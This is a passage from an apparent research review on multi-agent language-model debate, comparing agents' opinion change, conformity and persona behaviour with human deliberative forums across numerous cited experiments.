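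More time may not be the answer, however. Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to produce larger gains but found no positive effect of duration. The biggest difference came from group building, in which participants start by getting to know one another and, in the stronger versions, agree on their own rules for discussion. All of these forums lasted at least a day, so the finding is little evidence about discussions as short as the agents'. It does suggest that adding rounds would be a poor substitute for whatever group building does for people.

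People also received balanced information, and in many forums they heard from experts or advocates. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the index and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. The human gain of 0.099 therefore reflects the whole event, whereas the agents' gain of 0.029 comes from discussion alone, among models that probably already knew much of the relevant material. The human gain is also measured from before to after the event, while the agents' gain is measured against runs without discussion. This difference may be small, since the two human control groups that only answered the survey changed by −0.12 and 0.02.

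The second survey could also have discouraged agents from changing their answers, because its prompt listed all their previous ones and agents might repeat what they see. But the prompt also told them to update these answers "based on the deliberation", which encourages change. The runs without discussion can't fully separate these effects from the influence of what peers wrote.

The human scores for discourse quality come from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll that differed from the 12 assemblies in topic, format and participants. AQuA's developers also used Europolis as one of the sources for checking their measure, so AQuA should suit that event better than it suits text by language models. The agents' scores varied much less than the human ones. This may reflect a uniform style, but averaging could contribute if each agent score covers a whole session and each human score covers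 a single speech.

This mismatch matters for the claim that good talk hides poor reasoning. Scoring the same human groups on both their discussion and their outcome would show how far the two normally go together, and Niemeyer and colleagues suggest this comparison for future research. Without it, we know that the agents combined good discourse with a small gain, but not how unusual that combination would be among people.

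### Whether failing the test rules out deliberation

Some human forums would also fail the outcome test. The index fell in three of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, including one with 152 citizens. It would be odd to conclude that those citizens had not deliberated, since deliberation can go badly for many reasons. The test makes more sense as a way to check whether a system reliably gets the benefits that deliberation is supposed to bring.

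The diversity test raises a different problem, because it describes the group and doesn't show what the models could do with real disagreement. People who happen to agree may have nothing to deliberate about, but they could still be good at it in other company. Similarly, agents given identical instructions and run at temperature zero have few differing views, so their discussion is not deliberation in the full sense, but the same models could still be capable of it. The persona pilot tests this directly, though it is small and its prompts discouraged change.

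Jang and colleagues distinguish between judging a simulated deliberation by the ideals of deliberation, such as being balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons, and judging it by how closely it resembles what real people would do. Flechtner's benchmark combines the two. Lower diversity than in a human assembly is a serious defect in a simulation of citizens, but a lesser one in a panel of agents meant to find the best arguments about a policy, provided the arguments themselves are varied. Jang and colleagues found that agents could produce varied, reasoned arguments even when the spread of their opinions did not reliably match the public's.

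Flechtner's practical conclusion depends on a similar distinction, between tools and participants. A language model can summarise information, translate, or suggest a consideration that someone has missed, while people remain responsible for judging the reasons. Flechtner thinks these uses should be judged by the quality of the text and its effect on human reasoning. Giving a model's own conclusions weight in the decision requires stronger evidence.

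The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people and revises them after feedback, falls between these roles. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner does not dispute this result but argues that it could mean either that people worked through their differences or that the model found wording everyone could accept. Giving participants the Deliberative Reason Index survey before and after the process could help show which happened, because acceptable wording alone should not bring people's preferences into line with their reasons.

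## Do agents change their answers because of what others said?

Researchers can measure how much peers' messages change agents' answers by comparing debates with no-peer controls, in which agents reconsider without seeing those messages. In some experiments, debate appears to help but does no better than these controls.

### How a control can change the conclusion

Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B work on hard arithmetic problems over three rounds. A single agent's first answer was right 26 percent of the time, and the group's answer after debate was right 59 percent of the time. But the group reached 61 percent when the agents revised their answers over three rounds without seeing one another's work, and 63 percent when each agent instead read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Across three small models and two sets of questions, debate never beat the better of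 these two controls.

Giving agents unrelated reasoning also controls for the effect of a longer prompt, but that reasoning may still help them, since a method for one problem can apply to another. Bertalanič and Fortuna also put the debate condition at a disadvantage by cutting each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, when agents could write at least 350, so agents may have read some incomplete arguments.

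The control also needs to invite agents to reconsider in the same words as the debate, because the wording affects how often they change their answers. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. It changed 8.8 percent of them when asked to answer "again" and 16.7 percent when asked to "reconsider". If the debate used one wording and the control used the other, the comparison would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the peers.

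### One first answer, three ways to reconsider

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to five GPT-4o agents. They studied 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent reconsidered its first answer to each of these questions in three separate runs. In one run it saw only that answer, in another it also saw its four peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

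| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held when alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Held in all three runs | 1,687 | | | |
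| Other patterns | 143 | | | |

Agents changed their answers when alone in 37 percent of pairs. Strict conformity occurred in 29.3 percent of the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer when alone. Agents changed their answers when they saw reasons, but not before, in only 487 pairs, or 9 percent of the total. These changes introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

The table's categories are less clear-cut than they look, because each agent was run alone only once. Some agents that kept their answer in that run would have changed it in another. Even at temperature zero, where answers should vary least, two first attempts at the same science question under identical conditions gave different answers 22 percent of the time.

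In the published counts, the agent held its answer when alone but changed it after seeing peers' answers in 1,094 pairs, and did the reverse in 581. If peers' answers had no effect, the two counts should be about equal. The difference of 513, about 10 percent of all pairs, is the net increase in changes from showing agents their peers' answers. This could understate the peers' influence, because seeing a peer agree may have stopped some agents from changing. But peers did not necessarily cause all 960 cases of strict conformity. Running the agents alone a second time would show how often those that held the first time switch to a peer's answer by chance, which is the rate to compare with 29.3 percent.

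The prompts also differ from the standard debate protocol by giving the agent its earlier answer without the reasoning behind it. An agent in the third condition therefore reads four peers' arguments but not its own, which may make those arguments more influential than they would be in an ordinary debate.

### Better individual answers, but no better vote

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
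|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Peers' reasons made individual agents more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of the group's vote. Compared with having agents reconsider alone, giving them peers' reasons turned 107 wrong group answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones, while using 57 percent more tokens. One likely explanation is that many of the corrected agents joined a majority that was already right, which raises average accuracy without changing the group's answer. The gain in individual accuracy counts against the martingale account, which predicts no average improvement among identical agents.

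Simple counts of corrections and errors can make peers look less useful than they are, because an agent can't adopt a right answer that no peer has given. In cases where the agent started wrong and kept its answer when alone, 49 percent had no peer with the right answer, and only 11 percent had a majority of peers who were right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong agents that had at least one correct peer with right agents, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33 percent of the wrong agents corrected themselves, while 24 percent of the right agents adopted a wrong answer. When agents also saw their peers' reasons, the figures were 40 and 32 percent.

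This is good evidence that the agents did more than follow the majority. But corrections exceeded errors by 8.3 points when agents saw their peers' reasons and by 8.8 points when they saw only the answers. The agents could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but peers' reasoning did not improve this ability. An agent may recognise the right answer once a peer has given it, or it may hold right answers more firmly from the start.

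The results before adjustment show how strongly the response depended on the agent's support within the group:

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer: answers only | With reasons | Wrong agents that corrected themselves: answers only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| 1 | 42% | 61% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 44% |
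| 3 | 6% | 7% | 19% | 15% |

An agent that was alone in having the right answer almost always gave it up after reading four arguments against it. Seeing reasons made agents with no supporters more likely to change their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Among agents with three supporters, reasons had little effect on those with the right answer and made those with a wrong answer slightly less likely to correct it.

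Hao and colleagues also tested how the number of correct peers affects an agent's answer by choosing the peers' answers themselves. They took 250 cases in which an agent had first given a wrong answer and kept it when alone, and showed the agent four peer answers without reasons. When none of the four was correct, 5.6 percent of agents ended up with the right answer. This rose to 14 percent with one correct answer, 61 percent with two and 89 percent with three.

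Telling agents to resist their peers did not detectably improve accuracy. In another test, Hao and colleagues identified the fifth of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and told the agents in those cases not to change their answers merely because others disagreed. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 points, but corrections also fell, by 2.1 points.

### Other models and planted arguments

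Models vary widely in how often they change their answers without seeing those of peers. On the same exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. After seeing peers' answers, Qwen3-Plus changed 48 percent, so the peers' answers seem to have made it steadier. Without the control, that 48 percent would look like strong peer influence towards change. In both models, corrections and harmful changes were almost equally common among cases of strict conformity.

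Hao and colleagues tested how agents respond to bad arguments by planting a wrong answer in a message from a single peer. The message gave the answer alone or with a claim that it was correct, generic text, or a plausible but false argument about the question. The generic text used phrases that would suit any answer, such as "This option fits the overall context of the question". Each model saw the same 500 cases.

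| Message from the peer | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Generic text | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| False argument about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Compared with a simple claim that the answer was correct, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. In all three models, a false argument about the question was more persuasive than generic text. This suggests that the agents responded to the argument's content as well as to the appearance of reasoning, although the false arguments were also about 100 tokens longer.

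The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had appeared to lose a right answer after reading peers' reasons. They also told every agent that it had earlier given the correct answer, but GPT-4o had done so in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had first given the planted wrong answer, so "adopting" it may have meant returning to its original answer. The other two models had not given any of these earlier answers.

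Another of their tests used a much less selective sample of 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had each answered correctly. Each model then saw three peers choose a wrong answer and one choose the right one, with no reasons given. GPT-4o abandoned its right answer 5 percent of the time and Qwen3-Plus 3 percent.

Being persuaded by a specific false argument is a poor sign of deliberation, but it doesn't prove that an agent ignores the quality of arguments. The false arguments were plausible, and a careful person might also accept some of them.

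### Speaking order in moral dilemmas

The order in which agents speak also affects how often they revise their answers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide who is to blame, choosing posts on which readers had disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs for up to four rounds, stopping when they agreed on one of five verdicts.

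When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely revised its verdict. It did so in 3.1 percent of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6 percent against Gemini, while the other models' rates ranged from 28 to 41 percent. These rates include the many dilemmas on which the two models agreed immediately and had no reason to continue. Among debates that went past the first round, the differences are much larger:

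| Pair | Debates past the first round | Changed their first verdict in those debates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 339 | Claude 83%, GPT-4.1 9% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 464 | Gemini 89%, GPT-4.1 1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 470 | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |

When GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before giving its own, the two models agreed in the first round almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when they answered simultaneously. GPT-4.1 seems to follow a peer before it has committed to an answer but to resist one afterward. When Claude answered second, the models agreed only 40 percent of the time, so Claude, surprisingly, agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when answering independently.

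Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate these tendencies with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict $v$ a score. A higher score makes the verdict more likely:

$$\text{score}(v) = \theta_v + \phi_v + \alpha\,[v = v_{\text{own}}] + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\,n_{\text{prev}}(v) + \gamma_{\text{within}}\,n_{\text{within}}(v)$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the language model's general preference for the verdict and $\phi_v$ is how strongly the dilemma itself favours it. The term in brackets is 1 if the agent gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha$ measures inertia. The two $n$ terms count how often the verdict appeared in previous rounds and earlier in the current round, and the $\gamma$ terms measure how strongly the agent follows those counts.

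They report each effect as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 8.31 in favour of a verdict would raise the probability that an agent chooses it from 50 to 89 percent.

| Model | Verdict it gave last round | Each appearance in previous rounds | Each appearance earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

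Sachdeva and van Nuenen call the response to others' verdicts "conformity", but the agents always read an explanation alongside each verdict. Their statistical model counts only the verdicts, so its estimates of conformity include any persuasion by the explanations. The experiment shows that speaking order affects the outcome, but not whether GPT-4.1 followed Claude's verdict or was convinced by Claude's explanation.

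It also lacks a condition in which agents reconsider alone. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did ask each model for fresh verdicts without a debate partner. The fresh verdict differed from the model's first verdict in the debates 13 to 15 percent of the time for GPT-4.1, 22 to 29 percent for Claude and 46 to 47 percent for Gemini. Some of Gemini's many revisions may therefore reflect unstable answers. This comparison is rough because the models did not see their earlier verdicts, and Gemini also seemed to respond to the debate instructions themselves.

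The explanations changed along with the verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model identify the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two agents' values grew by 30 to 60 percent. One agent may have adopted the other's reasons, or certain values may go with certain verdicts, so that an agent that switched for any reason would cite the values that fit its new verdict.

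### Tone, choices and filler

Qian found a similar gap between what agents write and what they choose in the debates on 50 opinion questions. Before each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to attack weaknesses in every position, or no instruction about tone. Qian measured the debates at five layers:

| Layer | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
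| A | How far the agent reports agreeing with a peer's message | Strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones |
| B | How much agreement another model finds in the reply | Same rating as the agent's in 82–92% of replies |
| C | Whether the agent's choice changes after a turn | Changed in 4–5% of turns |
| D | How likely the agent is to repeat its choice, and how strongly it endorses its earlier statement | Choice nearly certain, endorsement sometimes weaker |
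| E | Whether its last choice matches its first | Same in 92–97% of comparisons |

The wording of these debates suggested far more disagreement than the agents' choices showed. Even without any tone instruction, the agents reported strong agreement in 65 to 92 percent of replies. Most therefore had little reason to change, so the last row doesn't prove that they were stubborn. To test a clearer conflict, Qian secretly told one agent in a mixed pair to oppose the conclusion of its peer's last message. The peer then changed its choice 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent in the corresponding ordinary debates. This is stronger evidence that opposition rarely changes these models' choices, although some of the assigned arguments may have been weak because they defended a conclusion the agent had rejected.

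An agent can also change its answer when its view has hardly changed. One question asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. GPT-5.6 Terra first chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, replied that people would ordinarily take the question to include same-sex relationships, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra had responded to a relevant point about what the question meant, but its view of homosexuality barely changed.

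The opposite happened when Terra and Inkling discussed whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Both completely disagreed with the idea, but Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university education is a fundamental right. Inkling withdrew the claim and kept its choice. A count of changed choices would include the first exchange but miss this one, even though Inkling gave up one of its reasons.

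Layer D tests for such smaller changes in the two open models, whose word probabilities Qian could read. The program shows an agent its earlier statement and asks how much it still agrees, from 1 for "completely disagree" to 7 for "completely agree". It does this once with the peer's real argument in the prompt and once with neutral filler of about the same length, which repeats a sentence about a moderator who "noted the time". The rest of the prompt stays the same, so the difference in agreement measures the effect of the peer's message.

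When both agents had reported leaning towards disagreement, the argument lowered Qwen3.8-27B's average rating from 6.74 to 5.81. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. These results show that a peer's message can weaken an agent's endorsement of what it wrote earlier, at least while the message is in its prompt. But the filler contains neither a reason nor an objection, so a message that said only "I disagree" might have lowered the rating too. Qian did not test such a message.

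The agents' own earlier answers also strongly influenced them. When Qwen3.8-27B saw only the question and had to respond without reasoning first, it gave a 46 percent probability to the option it later chose. This probability rose to 93 percent once its prompt included its own initial answer, and it stayed high through the later turns. For Inkling, the probabilities were 78 and 99 percent. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's inertia in the moral dilemmas.

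### From a peer's influence to a good reason

Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning influenced agents more than its final answer did. They removed one or the other from peers' messages to Qwen3.5-9B. Compared with no message, the answer alone multiplied the odds that the agent would favor the peer's answer over its own by about 1.8 on average, while the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. On questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 percent of the two effects combined in all three models they tested.

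This makes it hard to argue that agents only count answers. However, an argument usually makes clear which answer it supports even without its last line, so its measured effect may include some of the answer's own influence. Batra and colleagues also found that, in all three models, describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record had more effect than describing it as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public. An agent can use a track record, like a confidence score, without assessing the argument.

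More specific messages may also help agents change in the right direction. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) tested ordinary debate on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that agents with right answers were more likely to abandon them than agents with wrong answers were to correct them. Advice aimed at particular claims in a peer's work shifted the balance towards corrections in all six comparisons. This is closer to what deliberation requires, because the content of the messages affected which changes agents made as well as how many.

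The experiments by Hao and colleagues, Sachdeva and van Nuenen, and Qian do not compare good and bad arguments for the same answer. That comparison is possible even on questions of value. Suppose an agent opposes closing a town's main street to cars because shops need deliveries. A peer could argue for the closure by pointing out that the plan allows delivery vans before 10 a.m., or by stating just as confidently that the town hall is very old. If both messages changed the agent's answer equally often, the peer would have influenced the agent, but the quality of the argument would have made no difference.

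## Do personas hold and revise views as people do?

An agent that stands for a citizen should also start with an opinion that such a citizen might hold, and change it about as readily as that person would. An agent that responds well to good arguments could still change its mind too readily, because people have loyalties and experiences that make them slow to change theirs.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, measured how slow. They had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial claims in groups of four for about half an hour, and fitted a simple averaging model to the changes in their private opinions on a scale from 1 to 6. In each round, a person's new opinion is roughly

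$$x' = 0.92\,x + 0.08\,y$$

where $x$ is the person's previous opinion and $y$ is a discussion partner's public position. Someone at 2 whose partner is at 5 would move to about 2.2.

### Early personas drifted towards the model's own leaning

Personas built on 2023 models shifted their views much more. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, staged debates between Republican and Democratic agents on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent received only the instruction "You are an American", to show the model's leaning without a political persona. The agents privately rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10, before the debate and after each round.

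With GPT-3.5, the third agent kept its rating while the partisan agents moved towards it. The third agent leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so the Republican agents moved the most. The partisan agents moved in the same direction when the third agent was absent, and Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B behaved similarly.

Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate. People in like-minded groups often become more extreme, as Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley found with Labour and Conservative supporters in England. The agents' shift toward moderation may depend on the model, because *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that like-minded groups of agents shifted in ways that resemble those of people.

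To test whether the drift came from the model, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral on 2,000 political answers written by a Republican agent and reran the debates with the old persona prompts. The agents' ratings, including the Democrats', shifted towards Republican views. But every agent had a partner to talk to, so the experiments couldn't show whether the drift required a conversation.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, put GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities in groups of five to discuss international relations. They kept only agents whose first private answers were consistent with survey results from their countries. After a debate, 15.6 percent of private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything an agent had argued. Agents claimed the wrong nationality in 3.1 percent of messages. These rates were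 8.9 and 0.3 percent when the agents were told to collaborate instead of defending their opinions.

Baltaji and colleagues attribute other changes to peer pressure. Among agents that started as the only one in their group with their opinion and gave the same answer privately after the debate, 43 percent expressed a different opinion during it. But the figure was 71 percent in groups that started unanimous, where no peer disagreed. Unstable answers probably explain some of these changes, and mistakes by the agents that summarised the messages may also contribute.

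### Newer personas fail in different directions

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models still conform, and that conformity grew with the number of other participants up to five, then levelled off. But personas built on newer models don't all drift the same way.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared agents with 526 voters who attended America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. A deliberative poll surveys citizens before and after they read balanced material and discuss it. Each agent's prompt contained 13 facts about one participant, such as party, age and income. The agent answered the survey once without the material and once with it, and never saw its earlier answers.

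The event made people slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale, but GPT-5.1 personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Personas on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, by five to seven times the human amount, while those on DeepSeek V3 barely changed.

Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models were acting out stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the material. But in a control that replaced the material with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the human change. Almost any long text in the prompt may shift these answers. Compared with this control, the political material made GPT-5.1 personas 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini personas 0.61 points less hostile, so its content did matter. The comparison with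 people is less exact because they also had moderated discussions and could question experts.

Chuang and colleagues compared real discussions with simulated ones between "digital twins" of the participants, each built from a person's demographic details, first opinion and first public post. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group shrank by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.10 among people. One participant distrusted mainstream news throughout, but the twin said it had changed its mind and ended at the opposite end of the scale.

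Training the model on messages from other participants reduced the twins' convergence to 0.06, slightly less than in human groups. In *Point of Order* (2025), training also made simulated speakers at civic meetings more consistently recognisable over long discussions, although a speaker with a recognisable voice can still change its opinions.

Some personas don't reflect their assigned views even before the debate begins. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents drafted a constitution together, and one of them, Hegemon, was supposed to be an adversary. With two of the models, Hegemon's opening proposals were already as cooperative as the other agents'. Someone who read only the debate might have attributed that cooperation to peer pressure, so researchers need to check a persona's views before the debate starts.

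### The starting opinions of 640 simulated Koreans

Jang and colleagues began with that check. They used 640 personas, each with a short life story, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight questions from Korean national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate, such as whether the government should put environmental protection or economic growth first.

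With GPT-6-sol, the main model, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of survey respondents by 31 percentage points on average. With the other five models, it differed by 23 to 31 points. Personas often agreed almost unanimously where the public was split. For instance, all of them preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 percent of survey respondents.

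The differences between groups were also wrong. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol personas matched the direction of the human difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. Within groups, the personas varied less than people did. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same top two options almost half the time, compared with less than 8 percent of the time for two people matched in the same way.

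More detailed personas narrowed the gap but did not close it. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 39 with "You are a South Korean citizen", 30 with four demographic facts and 31 with the full life story. Using the original questionnaire, sampling at a higher temperature and switching to American personas did not close the gap either.

### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues ran each debate with six agents, three on each side of a question according to their survey answers. The agents spoke in random order for three rounds and could read everything said so far. After each round, they answered the survey question again in private. The program did not show them their earlier survey answers or tell them which side they had started on.

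Between 35 and 50 percent of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, depending on the question. To find out whether the other agents had caused these changes, Jang and colleagues reran the same agents in sealed monologues, in which each agent speaks three times but sees only its own earlier turns. Every room started with three of its six agents supporting the first-named option, and the table shows the average number supporting it at the end.

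| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change or expanding renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash support for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
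| Easier home loans or housing reserved for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In all of the six models except Qwen-3.8-flash, the average difference between debate and monologue was probably less than half an agent. Asking GPT-6-sol agents the survey question again without letting them speak changed 16 percent of answers and left the rooms close to an even split. Most of the movement therefore depended on the agents producing arguments, but they didn't need an audience or an opponent.

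The way the rooms were filled helps explain the large shifts. On most of these questions, nearly all personas had chosen the same side, so an evenly split room had to include three of the few exceptions. In many rooms, those three joined the side that most personas favoured. This resembles the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, except that the agents moved towards the answer the model usually gives when its prompt describes a particular person, which can be the opposite of its answer without a persona. For example, GPT-6-sol without a persona almost always chose renewables over adapting to climate change, but the rooms ended in favour of adaptation, which 97 percent of the personas had chosen in the survey.

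Peers had some effect. With GPT-6-sol, the final count in a room differed between a debate and a monologue by about a third of an agent more than it did between two runs of the same monologue. The effect was largest, at 1.2 agents, on the question of penalties versus voluntary efforts, the only one that had clearly divided the personas. Some of this influence cancels out in averages across rooms, because peers can push one room towards penalties and another away from them.

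The control also can't show that agents ignored their peers' reasons. All six agents in a room run on the same model, so a peer may offer an argument the agent would have thought of alone. Reading it could persuade the agent in a debate, just as writing it does in a monologue. A test of whether agents are persuaded by their peers' reasons or ignore them would need peers to contribute facts or arguments that the agent doesn't produce by itself.

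The transcripts give little indication of whether any agent changed sides. Two judge models from other companies scored debates in which 47 percent of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides and debates in which none did. The debates where no agent changed sides scored higher for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2) and for replying to others (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1), and about the same for justification. Only appeals to the common good were slightly more frequent in the debates where agents changed sides. Monologues scored as well as or better than debates on justification, respect and the common good. Two human annotators agreed only weakly about justification, so small differences in that score mean little.

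### One line that keeps agents in place

The rooms without movement came from an experiment on starting positions. Jang and colleagues added a line to each agent's prompt, in the opening round only, stating the side it had chosen in the survey: "You support the … side." The table shows the percentage of agents that had changed sides after three rounds. For the last column, the researchers removed each agent's own turns from the transcript before asking it the survey question.

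| Model | No reminder | Position restated | Restated, own turns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6-luna | 49 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 | 1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46 | 11 | 43 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44 | 5 | 32 |

The line seems to work mainly by leading the agents to argue for their side in the first round, and those arguments then keep them on that side later. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, hiding the agent's own turns restored movement to 47 percent, while hiding the turns of a peer on the same side had no effect.

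Two other experiments fit this account. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitude of cities and then let it reconsider, usually after showing it invented advice attributed to another model. It changed 32.5 percent of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when that answer was visible. Chuang and colleagues removed the first opinion and first post from the memory of twins built on GPT-4o-mini, and the twins' private opinions then converged almost twice as much.

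People don't need such a reminder, because they usually remember what they thought an hour ago. An agent without its first answer in the prompt is therefore a poor model of a person who changes sides. But the reminder doesn't make the comparison fair, because "You support this side" can work as an instruction as well as a memory, and Jang and colleagues say they can't tell which it was. The agents may also have been keeping their answers consistent, or persuading themselves by repeatedly writing reasons.

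Visible initial answers might also explain why Qian's opinion committees hardly changed their views while the Korean agents changed theirs. Qian's agents saw the initial answers before each turn, but the Korean agents saw theirs only when the program restated them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments also differ in their questions, models and use of personas. A direct test would hide the initial answers from Qian's committees and show the Korean agents theirs as a neutral record, such as "Before the discussion, you chose this option."

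### The same argument under different names

Jang and colleagues also tested how much it matters who makes an argument. They showed each agent one statement opposing its current position on a nuclear power dispute. The wording stayed the same, but the label attributed the statement to the agent's own last turn, an expert or another participant, or gave no source. The table shows the percentage of agents that moved to the side the statement supported.

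| Model | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

In every model, the same argument was less effective with a peer's name attached than with no name. This is hard to explain if the agents were weighing reasons, since the reasons were identical. It also conflicts with the view that agents readily conform to their peers, at least when only one peer disagrees.

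The figures in the "own last turn" column measure consistency with the transcript more than persuasion. An agent that finds its own name on an argument for the other side appears to have already changed its mind, so it may only be continuing in that direction. A person with no memory of the conversation might do the same.

Labels also matter when they contain no information about expertise. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no group label. When the program assigned the model to "Group Blue", the rate rose to 16.4 percent for peers in the same group and fell to 4.2 percent for peers in "Group Green". The models reacted to who their peers were as well as to what the peers said, like the GPT-3.5 agents that changed their opinions after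 merely learning the other participants' nationalities.

Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7 percent, and removed most of the group differences. Jang and colleagues ran the debating agents in the Korean experiments with reasoning switched off, so the same models might treat a peer's argument more evenly if they could reason before answering.

### A real panel that barely moved

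In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after it had studied the issue, and after a final three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first survey, choosing respondents who matched the panel by opinion, sex and age. Each agent's prompt gave its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then either debated in groups of six or wrote sealed monologues.

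The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
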